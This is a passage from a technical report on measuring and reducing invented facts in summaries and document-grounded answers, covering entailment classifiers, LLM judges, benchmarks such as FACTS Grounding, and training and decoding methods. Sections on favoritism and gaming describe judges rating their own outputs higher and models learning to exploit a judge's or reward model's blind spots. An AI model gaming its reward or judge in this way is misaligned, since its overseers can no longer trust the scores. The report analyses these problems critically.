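A source entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. An entailment classifier takes both as input and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). In the library example, it should label the wrong figure a contradiction and the protest neutral.

Many classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a typical check of a long document has several steps:

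1. Split the output into sentences or smaller facts.
2. Split the source into chunks.
3. Score each sentence against each chunk.
4. Keep the highest entailment score that the sentence gets from any chunk.
5. Flag the sentence if that score is too low.

Rykov and colleagues use this method, with chunks that overlap by one sentence so that no content is lost at the boundaries. They also break a sentence into increasingly detailed facts. If the source has enoki mushrooms growing in China and the answer has "northern China", the classifier can accept "cultivated in China" and reject "cultivated in northern China", which traces the error to the word "northern".

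Keeping the highest score works if a single chunk contains all the evidence. If a sentence combines a cost from page 2 with a vote from page 40, no chunk supports all of it, and the classifier may wrongly flag it as unsupported. The classifier can also accept an unsupported sentence, such as "She resigned on Friday", because the source mentions someone else's resignation.

Classifiers can also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of source. AlignScore, an entailment classifier trained on 15 collections of text, did badly on RAGTruth's business descriptions, where the source is a structured record. It flagged many supported sentences as unsupported, and Huang and Lane suspect that its training data included no such records.

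### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a language model that receives the source, the output and a rubric (the instructions for labeling). Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested seven prompts. Under the instructions in one of the best, the judge must give each sentence of the output one of four labels, with a short reason. For "supported" and "contradictory", the judge must also quote the relevant part of the source. Another label is for sentences that need no evidence, such as greetings. The judge must be very strict and use no world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial".

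A judge that followed this rubric correctly would label the library summary as follows:

| Sentence | Label | Quotation from the source |
|---|---|---|
| The vote to close | Supported | "voted by seven to four on Tuesday to close the town's Eastgate library" |
| £210,000 | Contradictory | "The closure will save £120,000 a year" |
| The protest | Unsupported | None |
| Short of money | Unsupported | None |
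| The 1964 Act | Unsupported | None |

One unsupported or contradictory sentence is enough to fail the whole summary. Under the rubric, the sentence saying that the council is short of money counts as unsupported, because the newspaper item contains no indisputable evidence for it. In practice, an automatic judge might still accept the sentence as a fair inference, as a human annotator might. The quotations are useful because a program can check whether they appear in the source.

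A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a whole response was accurate, it passed 94% of the responses that people had labeled ungrounded (not fully supported by the source). With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, it passed 32% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

A rubric can also include the wrong criteria. Huang and Lane's prompt is meant to find statements that the source does not support, but one of its steps is to mark text that is "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant". A judge that followed this step literally would flag faithful sentences as off topic, as some of Tang and colleagues' human annotators did.

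### Testing judges on natural errors

Researchers validate a judge by running it on outputs that people have already labeled and counting the disagreements. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way on their collection of answers based on long texts. The judge matched the final human label 74.9% of the time, close to the 77% accuracy of their individual annotators (though the two figures may not be based on the same unit). It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but people had accepted 40% of the answers it flagged.

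Long sources were harder for judges, as they seem to be for people. The judge's F1 score was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for texts over 5,000. The other five detectors also did worse on the long texts.

A validation set can be misleadingly easy if its hallucinations are artificial. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a language model had written wrong answers on request. The same method scored 0.67 on natural hallucinations in RAGTruth and 0.66 on those in Chen and colleagues' collection, so wrong answers written on request evidently look different from natural hallucinations.

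### SHAM-Bench

Huang and Lane's *SHAM-Bench* tests detectors on more varied material. It contains 6,461 outputs with human span labels, covering six tasks: summaries, answers from passages, descriptions from data, translations, open-domain answers and biographies. For open-domain answers and biographies, Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve text to serve as the source.

The table gives F1 scores by sentence for the three tasks closest to this report's subject, and the average over all six tasks.

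| Detector | Type | Answers from passages | Descriptions | Summaries | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted judge | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| LettuceDetect | Classifier trained on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| RAGTruth model | Language model trained on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | Entailment classifier | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
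| AlignScore | Entailment classifier | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GPT-5-mini has the best average by sentence. When detectors had to mark the exact words, the RAGTruth model came first with 0.52 and GPT-5-mini second with 0.50. But all the answers from passages and all the descriptions come from RAGTruth, so the two detectors trained on that collection had seen very similar examples. The RAGTruth model scored 0.85 by sentence on RAGTruth's own news summaries but only 0.35 on FaithBench's. GPT-5-mini scored highest on FaithBench, but its 0.49 was still poor.

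These averages should be read with some caution because Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each output separately and to give a detector a perfect score when it marks nothing in an output without hallucinations. About 70% of RAGTruth's answers have none, so a detector that never flagged anything would score around 0.7 on them, higher than GPT-5-mini and both entailment classifiers, despite catching no errors.

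Huang and Lane also looked at what GPT-5-mini missed. People had marked 10,066 spans, and the judge's marks overlapped with 7,542 of them (75%). GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 that were missed entirely:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Doubtful human label | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language, such as "cozy" | 3% |

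The first category covers marks on text that the source supports, marks on fair paraphrases, and marks that are only fragments or duplicates. If the sorting is right, about 1,600 of the human marks were faulty, and the judge missed 11% of the genuine ones rather than 25%.

There is considerable doubt about GPT-5.4's sorting because no person checked it. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini and may miss the same errors. It was also given only the disputed marks that GPT-5-mini had missed, so nobody knows how many of the marks on which GPT-5-mini and the annotators overlapped were doubtful too. Huang and Lane describe the percentages as approximate. The percentages would have been much more informative if people had rechecked even 100 of the missed spans.

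### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests whether models' answers keep to long documents. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as law, medicine and finance but need no expert knowledge or difficult reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues published 860 prompts and kept the other 859 private so that developers could not train on all of them.

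The judges also check whether each response does what the user asked, so a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. The paper gives the example of a request for the main causes of the Great Depression. A response that it was "a difficult time in history with many causes and effects" is safe but unhelpful, so it counts as a failure. In the original version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, and disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

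The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Both teams validated their judges against human labels. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
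|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 of 62 | 18 of 344 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 of 62 | 39 of 344 |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 62 | 59 of 344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

The newer judges were not clearly better, though they were tested on a different set of responses that may have been harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the ungrounded responses. Its accuracy was 76% and GPT-5's was 72%, while a judge that passed every response would have scored 79%. Because accuracy can favor such a judge, both teams chose judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded responses. Both newer judges had a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100, compared with about 44 for a judge that passed everything.

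These errors do not cancel out. People accepted 79% of the 320 responses in the newer set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 77% and GPT-5 accepted 64%, an average of 70% for the two models. If the judges underestimate accuracy by as much on the leaderboard, its scores are several points too low.

The latest published scores, from December 2025, are the percentages of responses that were grounded and also addressed the request. Their margins of error are 2 to 3 points.

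| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored nearly 20 points below GPT-5. Subtracting a score from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some failures are evasive answers. The scores also can't be compared with those from the original version, where the best model got 83.6%, because that version used different judges.

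### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a well-known leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries. It scores the summaries with a classifier that it built itself. Vectara has a commercial interest in that classifier looking reliable, so the rates are best treated as a vendor's measurement. (Google also ranks its own models on FACTS Grounding with one of its own models as a judge, but it publishes the judge's errors alongside the scores.)

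A classifier of this kind can miss a single wrong digit in an otherwise accurate summary, or two true statements that mislead when combined. Huang and Lane did not test Vectara's classifier, but the two entailment classifiers they tested scored only 0.35 and 0.38 on FaithBench's summaries. Those summaries are unusually difficult, so scores on ordinary summaries should be higher.

False alarms matter more on a leaderboard where the best models rarely hallucinate. Suppose a classifier catches half of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 3% of the faithful ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 2% would get a measured rate of 3.9%, and a model with a true rate of 4% would get 4.9%. The second model hallucinates twice as often, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher.

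### Favoritism, shared mistakes and gaming

Error rates understate the case for automatic judges, because the human labels are also imperfect. When two of the judges in Atasoy and colleagues' study both contradicted a human label, human reviewers usually sided with the judges. A judge also doesn't get tired, and it applies the same rubric to every model, which helps with comparisons even if the absolute hallucination rates are wrong.

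That advantage disappears if the judge treats some models differently from others. Jacovi and colleagues found that their judges rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than other models' outputs. This was small compared with the differences between models; GPT-4o, for instance, scored Gemini 1.5 Flash ten points above itself on the public prompts. Using several judges from different companies reduces the effect, though the newer version of FACTS Grounding uses only two.

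The top four models in the December 2025 table all came from the two companies that supplied the judges, so the judges may have favored their own companies' models. Such favoritism can't explain the whole ranking, because o3 and o4-mini are also OpenAI models and scored far below Claude. Human labels for each model's responses would show whether the judges were more lenient than people when grading some of the models.

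Mistakes that the judge shares with the model are harder to notice than favoritism. If a model assumes that two adults arguing over who will collect a child are the parents, a judge trained on similar data may well make the same assumption. OpenAI ran this risk when it used GPT-4 to help classify GPT-4's own outputs.

Chen and colleagues gave their judge three worked examples and tested it against two sets of labels. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels from a language model, apparently the same judge without the examples, but 0.69 against human labels. A smaller model trained on human labels did slightly worse on the model's labels than on the human ones, with accuracies of 69% and 73%. Agreement between related models can therefore be misleading, and anyone who validates a judge against another model's labels could mistake a mediocre judge for an excellent one.

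Developers can also optimize a model against a judge, deliberately or not. If they keep whichever version scores best, they will favor versions that invent less, but also versions whose inventions the judge overlooks. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with a reward model, whose scores eventually rose while people's opinion of the summaries fell. Private prompts don't prevent this, because the developer learns to exploit the judge's weakness, not the answers to particular prompts. If a judge passes half of all ungrounded responses, a model's score could improve a lot without the model inventing any less.

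### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between a judge and people. They can have the judge label every output, have people label a random subset, and use the subset to correct the judge's rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general form of this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For a hallucination rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the subset

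Suppose a judge checks 2,000 summaries and flags 340, or 17%. Annotators label a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's labels.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| People find a hallucination | 24 | 18 |
| People find none | 6 | 152 |

In the subset, annotators found hallucinations in 42 summaries (21%) and the judge flagged 30 (15%), so the judge's rate was 6 points too low. The judge flagged 17% of all 2,000 summaries, which gives a corrected estimate of 17% + 6% = 23%. This is higher than the annotators' 21% because the subset happened to contain a slightly smaller share of flagged summaries than the full set.

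The margin of error for the 200 human labels alone would be 5.6 points. Adding the judge's labels reduces it to just under 5, about the same as if people had labeled 270 summaries. The margin shrinks because only disagreements between the judge and the annotators add much uncertainty to the correction. If they had disagreed on 8 summaries instead of 24, the margin would have been about 3.2 points, which would take more than 600 human labels without the judge.

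A weak judge adds almost nothing at full weight. With the error rates of Chen and colleagues' judge and the same numbers of outputs, the margin would be about 6.7 points, compared with 6.6 for the human labels alone. A refinement of the method gives an unreliable judge less weight. Giving this judge about half weight would reduce the margin to 5.8 points.

Unlike the correction for annotators' errors, this one does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. However, it treats the human labels as correct, so it does not correct for hallucinations that the annotators miss. The subset must also be random. If people checked only the outputs that the judge flagged, they would never find the 18 hallucinations that the judge passed in the example.

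Annotators need to label a separate subset of each model's outputs, because a correction based on one model's outputs would miss any bias the judge has toward another's. At Rashkin and colleagues' pace for news summaries, one annotator would take about 15 hours to label 200 summaries and 147 hours to label all 2,000.

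## What reduces invented facts, as judged by people?

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing the examples a model learns from, the rewards it gets in training, the way it chooses words, or the rules for when to decline to answer. Papers on each method report improvements, but only a few include human counts of hallucinations before and after the change. Many rely on automatic scores, which can sometimes improve even when the model invents just as many facts.

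Hallucination counts by human annotators can also mislead, because the easiest way for a model to invent fewer facts is to write less. A drop in hallucinations is much more convincing if annotators also counted what the outputs left out.

### Cleaning the training examples

A model trained on summaries with unsupported statements is likely to add such statements itself. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* tests whether removing them from the training data helps. Two medical experts marked everything the source did not support in 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. They found 286 hallucinations.

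Most of these were probably not mistakes. The source was only one section of the hospital record, and the doctors could have taken a dose or a date from another section or from the patient. A model given only that section has no basis for such details, but training on examples like these teaches it to supply them anyway.

The researchers removed or replaced every marked hallucination by hand. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five original summaries in its prompt, with five cleaned ones, and with none. Each version summarized the same 20 records. The two experts marked the summaries in shuffled order so they could not tell which model wrote each one.

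| Model and examples | Hallucinations in 20 summaries | Per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 52 | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 31 | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 14 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 8 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning reduced Llama 2's hallucinations by 40%. Its summaries stayed about the same length and missed about as many key facts, so shorter or less complete summaries don't explain the reduction. They contained more medical jargon, with 1.68 terms per summary instead of 1.05. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, while contradictions went from 3 to 4. This is roughly what one would expect if cleaning trains a model not to add information but doesn't train it to report the source more accurately.

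Twenty summaries is a small sample, however. If the two sets were separate samples, the difference of 1.05 hallucinations per summary would have a margin of error of about 1.4, so it could be due to chance. Both copies summarized the same records, so the margin would fall to about 1 if their counts had a correlation of 0.5. GPT-4's improvement is too small to interpret. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so a developer with a capable model might do better to drop flawed examples than to spend days cleaning them.

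The two experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.629 on the doctors' summaries and 0.826 on the generated ones. These figures are based only on how many hallucinations each expert found in a summary, so two experts who each marked three entirely different errors would count as agreeing perfectly. When the researchers compared the marked words instead, the F1 score was 0.479 for the doctors' summaries and 0.440 for the generated ones, so the experts agreed no better on where the errors were in the generated summaries than in the doctors'. The counts in the table come from the labels the experts settled on after discussion.

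Zahraei and colleagues applied the same idea to preference data by rebuilding the pairs, but they used a language model to judge the results, so the human evidence for cleaning data is still mainly the 20 summaries per model from 2024.

### GPT-4's corrections of its own answers

For GPT-4, OpenAI had the model produce its own training pairs for closed-domain tasks:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all hallucinations. If it finds none, the process moves on.
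3. It rewrites the answer without the hallucinations it listed.
4. It checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewritten answer as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

OpenAI added these pairs to the data for the reward model, which learned to score the rewritten answers higher. With the library summary, GPT-4 might list the £210,000, the protest and the 1964 Act as inventions, then write a version that gives £120,000 and leaves out the other two. Because the two versions are otherwise similar, the reward model has a good chance of learning to penalize the inventions. By contrast, in an ordinary ranking, a labeler might prefer a summary for its tone.

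The weakness is that this method relies on GPT-4 to identify hallucinations. If GPT-4 doesn't flag "The council is short of money", the sentence stays in both versions, so the pair doesn't train the reward model to penalize it. If GPT-4 wrongly flags a supported sentence, the pair trains the reward model to score the version without it higher.

OpenAI reports that its work on hallucinations raised GPT-4's accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA to around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. This gain is poor evidence for the effect of the pairs, because TruthfulQA is an open-domain test and the figure also reflects separate training on answers that users had flagged as false. The 29-point closed-domain gain doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs either, because it compares GPT-4 with a different model. A direct test would have people label closed-domain answers from two copies of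 GPT-4, only one of them trained with the pairs.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the spans they liked and disliked in a response and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each version formed a preference pair with the one before it. A summary with three disliked spans would give three pairs, each with a single correction. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons of two responses or on complete rewrites. But annotators could dislike a span for any reason, so the result may not hold for invented facts.

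### Rewards for separate sentences

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives one score to the whole output. A low score for the library summary would not show which of its five sentences caused it.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave separate scores to separate parts of an answer. Crowd workers read answers to questions alongside passages containing the relevant facts. They marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that were wrong or that the passages could not verify. They also noted any important information that the answer had left out. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of the three kinds of error and combined their scores:

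reward at a token = sum of (weight × score) for every segment that ends there − β × log(*p*_new / *p*_initial)

A segment is part of a sentence when scoring relevance, a full sentence when scoring factual errors, and the whole answer when scoring missing information. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the initial model. In the paper's example, the first sentence of an answer, that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, gets a factual score of −0.5. The next sentence, that water boils at a lower temperature there, gets +0.5. A single overall score of −0.35 would have penalized both sentences.

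Workers marked spans of text, but the factual reward applies to whole sentences. Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four answers by overall quality. Workers also agreed more on each kind of error than on the rankings.

In both human and automatic evaluation, the model trained with this method made fewer errors of every kind than a model trained on overall preferences or one with supervised fine-tuning alone. It also left out less information, so it can't have reduced its factual errors simply by omitting things. However, the model was T5-large, which is very small by current standards, and the reference answers averaged only about 65 words.

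The three rewards also conflicted, so a developer has to choose their weights. Weighting factual errors heavily favors cautious answers, but more doubtful details get included when completeness has a heavy weight.

*Text2Grad* (2025) replaces the workers' marks with a model's written critiques, which it converts into rewards for individual tokens. On summaries, training on critiques with step-by-step reasoning gave better results than training on human-marked spans. The comparison measured general quality, so it does not show that a model can find invented facts better than people can.

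### An entailment classifier as the reward

A developer can avoid collecting feedback by using an entailment classifier as the reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers this way in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The model writes a summary, the classifier scores how well the source supports it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This requires no reference summaries, so the developer can train on any collection of documents.

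Roit and colleagues warn that more consistent summaries may be less informative or copy more from the source. For the library item, a summary that copies "Westmere council voted by seven to four on Tuesday to close the town's Eastgate library" should score close to the maximum. A good paraphrase might score lower if the classifier has trouble matching the wording, and a summary that also gives the saving risks getting the figure wrong. Training on this reward alone therefore favors summaries that copy a single sentence.

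As with any automatic judge, the model can also learn to exploit errors the classifier misses, so people need to check the results. Newer methods such as *FaithRL* (2026) extend faithfulness rewards to the steps of a model's reasoning, which creates more opportunities for this exploitation.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Other methods change how a model picks each word, without changing its training. A model may follow what it learned in training even when the source contradicts it. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. Given a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups.

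Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the source and once without, and favors tokens that the source made more likely. If *c* is the source, *x* the request and *y* the output so far, the new probability of a token is proportional to

*p*(token | *c*, *x*, *y*) × [*p*(token | *c*, *x*, *y*) / *p*(token | *x*, *y*)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In practice, programs apply the same formula to logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

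softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the source − α × logits without it]

Suppose LLaMA gives "Two" a probability of 50% and "Three" 40% with the document, and 80% and 5% without it. With α = 1, "Two" gets a weight of 0.50 × (0.50 / 0.80), or 0.31, while "Three" gets 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.05), or 3.2. If these were the only candidates, "Three" would have a probability of 91%.

Shi and colleagues report only automatic scores and did not have people check the summaries for invented facts. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, a classifier that checks factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The score for FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, rose only from 90.4 to 93.1.

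The method's effect on conflicting answers is clearer, because the right answer is known in advance. One test replaces the answer in a document with a random name, and a faithful model should then give the new name. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. FLAN-T5 11B improved from 73.0% to 77.1%, but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered documents.

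These results suggest that the method helps when a model relies too much on what it learned in training, but it may not help when the model adds plausible details. For example, an article about a library closure makes a sentence about protesting residents more likely than it would be without the article, so the formula could favor that sentence even if the article mentions no protest.

Those models are now several years old, and instruction training had already removed much of the problem in FLAN-T5. But Zahraei and colleagues found that newer models still misreport documents that conflict with their training, and the method addresses this kind of conflict. It would be worth having people check whether the method reduces silent inversions in a recent model.

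*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a variant that keeps the source in both runs. In one run, it disables the parts of the model that retrieve information from earlier text, which should make the model hallucinate more. It then steers the output away from that run's predictions. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar contrast to estimate how uncertain an answer is. This could help a developer decide which answers to check.

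Many newer methods change a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and choosing a word. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works. Of these, 48 concern internal activations, including 29 from 2026. The review emphasizes this area by design, so the proportion overstates its popularity. Changing activations can have side effects. In one earlier experiment, it raised the share of LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. The result is also open-domain, so it doesn't show that the model would keep to a source.

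Both approaches need access to the model's internals. A customer who can only send it text and read the reply has to change the prompt or check the result instead.

### Quoting first and revising afterward

One change to the prompt is to have the model quote supporting passages from the source before it writes each sentence. For the library item, it would quote "The closure will save £120,000 a year" before writing about the saving. It would find nothing to quote about a protest, so it should leave the protest out. The quotations also help a person check the output faster.

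Huang points out that if the model misses a passage, the output may omit a true and relevant fact. Quoting also can't prevent every invented fact, because the model could still combine two accurate quotations into a false claim.

An extraction step can even increase hallucinations. In Asgari and colleagues' study, GPT-4's medical notes contained far more hallucinations when the model first broke the transcript into separate facts than with another setup. The model wrote those facts in its own words, though, and an error in one could easily carry over into the note. Exact quotations are safer because a program can check them against the transcript.

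Alternatively, the model can write a draft and then check each claim. This helps only if the check brings in something the draft left out. In closed-domain tasks, the model can reread the source and may find, for example, a date it missed the first time. Tests on reasoning problems have found that a model that revises without new evidence or outside feedback may keep its errors or introduce new ones. Tests of revision should therefore count new errors as well as corrected ones.

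The best human evidence on revision comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Huang describes. Two editing systems revised the same drafts with the same retrieved evidence. One, EFEC, was a model trained to correct errors. The other, RARR, looked for disagreements between the draft and the evidence and tried to change only what was necessary. People judged how well the evidence supported each sentence and whether the revision preserved what the draft had meant to say. These are the results for 150 passages on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

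| Editor | Gain in support from the evidence | Drafts with intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 12.9 points | 16.0% |
| RARR | 8.0 points | 90.0% |

EFEC scored higher than RARR on support, but it usually changed what the draft was about or removed part of it, which most users would not accept as a correction. RARR also scored higher on intent and lower on support for two other kinds of draft.

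The editors used evidence from a search, so this was not strictly a closed-domain test. Checking a draft against a supplied document should be easier because the system doesn't have to find the evidence first. The same trade-off applies, though, because an editor could remove every hallucination from a summary by deleting most of it.

### When the source has no answer

If a user asks when the Eastgate library will close, the right reply is that the newspaper item doesn't give a date. Models often guess in such cases. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes this partly to tests that mark each answer as either right or wrong.

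Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model whose best guess has a probability *p* of being right averages *p* points by guessing and none by abstaining. To maximize its score, it should guess whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong. This remains true if the model can search for documents, because the search may not find the answer.

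The researchers propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

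For closed-domain questions, the effect depends on what the test includes. Suppose a cautious model and a bold one are each asked 100 questions about supplied documents, and only 80 of the questions can be answered from those documents.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 80 answerable questions | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers to them | 0 | 4 |
| Needless refusals | 8 | 0 |
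| Invented answers to the other 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the test includes only the 80 answerable questions, the bold model wins by 95% to 90%, and the developer never sees the 20 inventions. If the test includes all 100 questions and counts "the document does not say" as correct when it is true, the cautious model wins by 92 to 76. So right-or-wrong scoring doesn't have to reward guessing if the test contains enough unanswerable questions and counts abstaining on them as correct. A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer would also put the cautious model ahead on the 80 answerable questions alone, by 72 points to 64.

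The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but an abstention could still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Most of the ten test knowledge, mathematics or programming instead of faithfulness to a document, so their influence on closed-domain behavior is indirect. The researchers also inferred from incentives what a model that maximized its score would do, but did not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Human preferences may matter just as much, since crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked refusals down more heavily than factual errors.

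Developers can also build abstention into how the model chooses words. Huang describes contrastive decoding with abstention, which combines predictions from a prompt without the source, a prompt with it, and a prompt that tells the model to abstain. If the model seems unsure both with and without the source, the abstaining prompt gets more weight. However, a model can be confident about a claim the source doesn't support, such as a date the document never mentions.

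Researchers can measure needless refusals by asking a question about two versions of a document, the original and one altered so that it no longer answers the question. A good model answers from the original and abstains on the altered version. A model that always refuses does perfectly on the altered documents but fails on all the originals.

A model can also decline to answer only part of a question. If a user asks when and why the library will close, the model can reply that the closure will save £120,000 a year and that the item gives no date. This is far more useful than declining the whole question, but a test that labels whole responses as answers or refusals can't score it properly.

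### Lower rates from saying less

Huang separates how often a model answers from how often its answers are wrong:

wrong answers among all questions = share answered × share of those answers that are wrong

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, an open-domain test, show why the distinction matters. The last column gives the error rate OpenAI reported, and the middle column is calculated from its figures.

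| Model | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 76% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 48% | 54% | 26% |

The newer model's error rate is 49 points lower than o4-mini's. Most of the difference could come from answering fewer questions, since o4-mini's error rate would have fallen to about 36% if it had declined questions at random until it answered only 48%. But random refusals would also have halved o4-mini's right answers, from 24% to about 12%, and the newer model still got 22% right. So the newer model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

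The same check works for summaries. Suppose a model's summaries average ten supported facts and one invented fact. After a change to the model, they average four supported facts and 0.4 invented ones. The number of invented facts per summary has fallen by 60%, but so has the number of supported facts, so one fact in eleven is still invented. By contrast, after training on cleaned examples, Llama 2 wrote patient summaries with 1.6 hallucinations per hundred words, down from 2.7, and omitted no more key facts than before.

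Conformal factuality, another method in Huang's review, splits a draft into claims, scores how uncertain each one is, and deletes those above a threshold that the developer sets using labeled examples. Under certain assumptions, the method guarantees a chosen level of accuracy on average, though not for any particular output. A strict threshold can leave very little of the draft.

A combined score for truth and informativeness can rise even when fewer answers are true. DoLa, a decoding method that compares predictions from different layers of a model, raised the share of LLaMA-33B's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share that were informative rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

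How much omission to accept depends on the task. In the medical notes Asgari and colleagues studied, major omissions were far more common than major hallucinations, so a method that removed every invented fact but left out slightly more of each consultation could have made the notes more dangerous. A lawyer who will read the full witness statement anyway might reasonably prefer a short summary with nothing invented in it.
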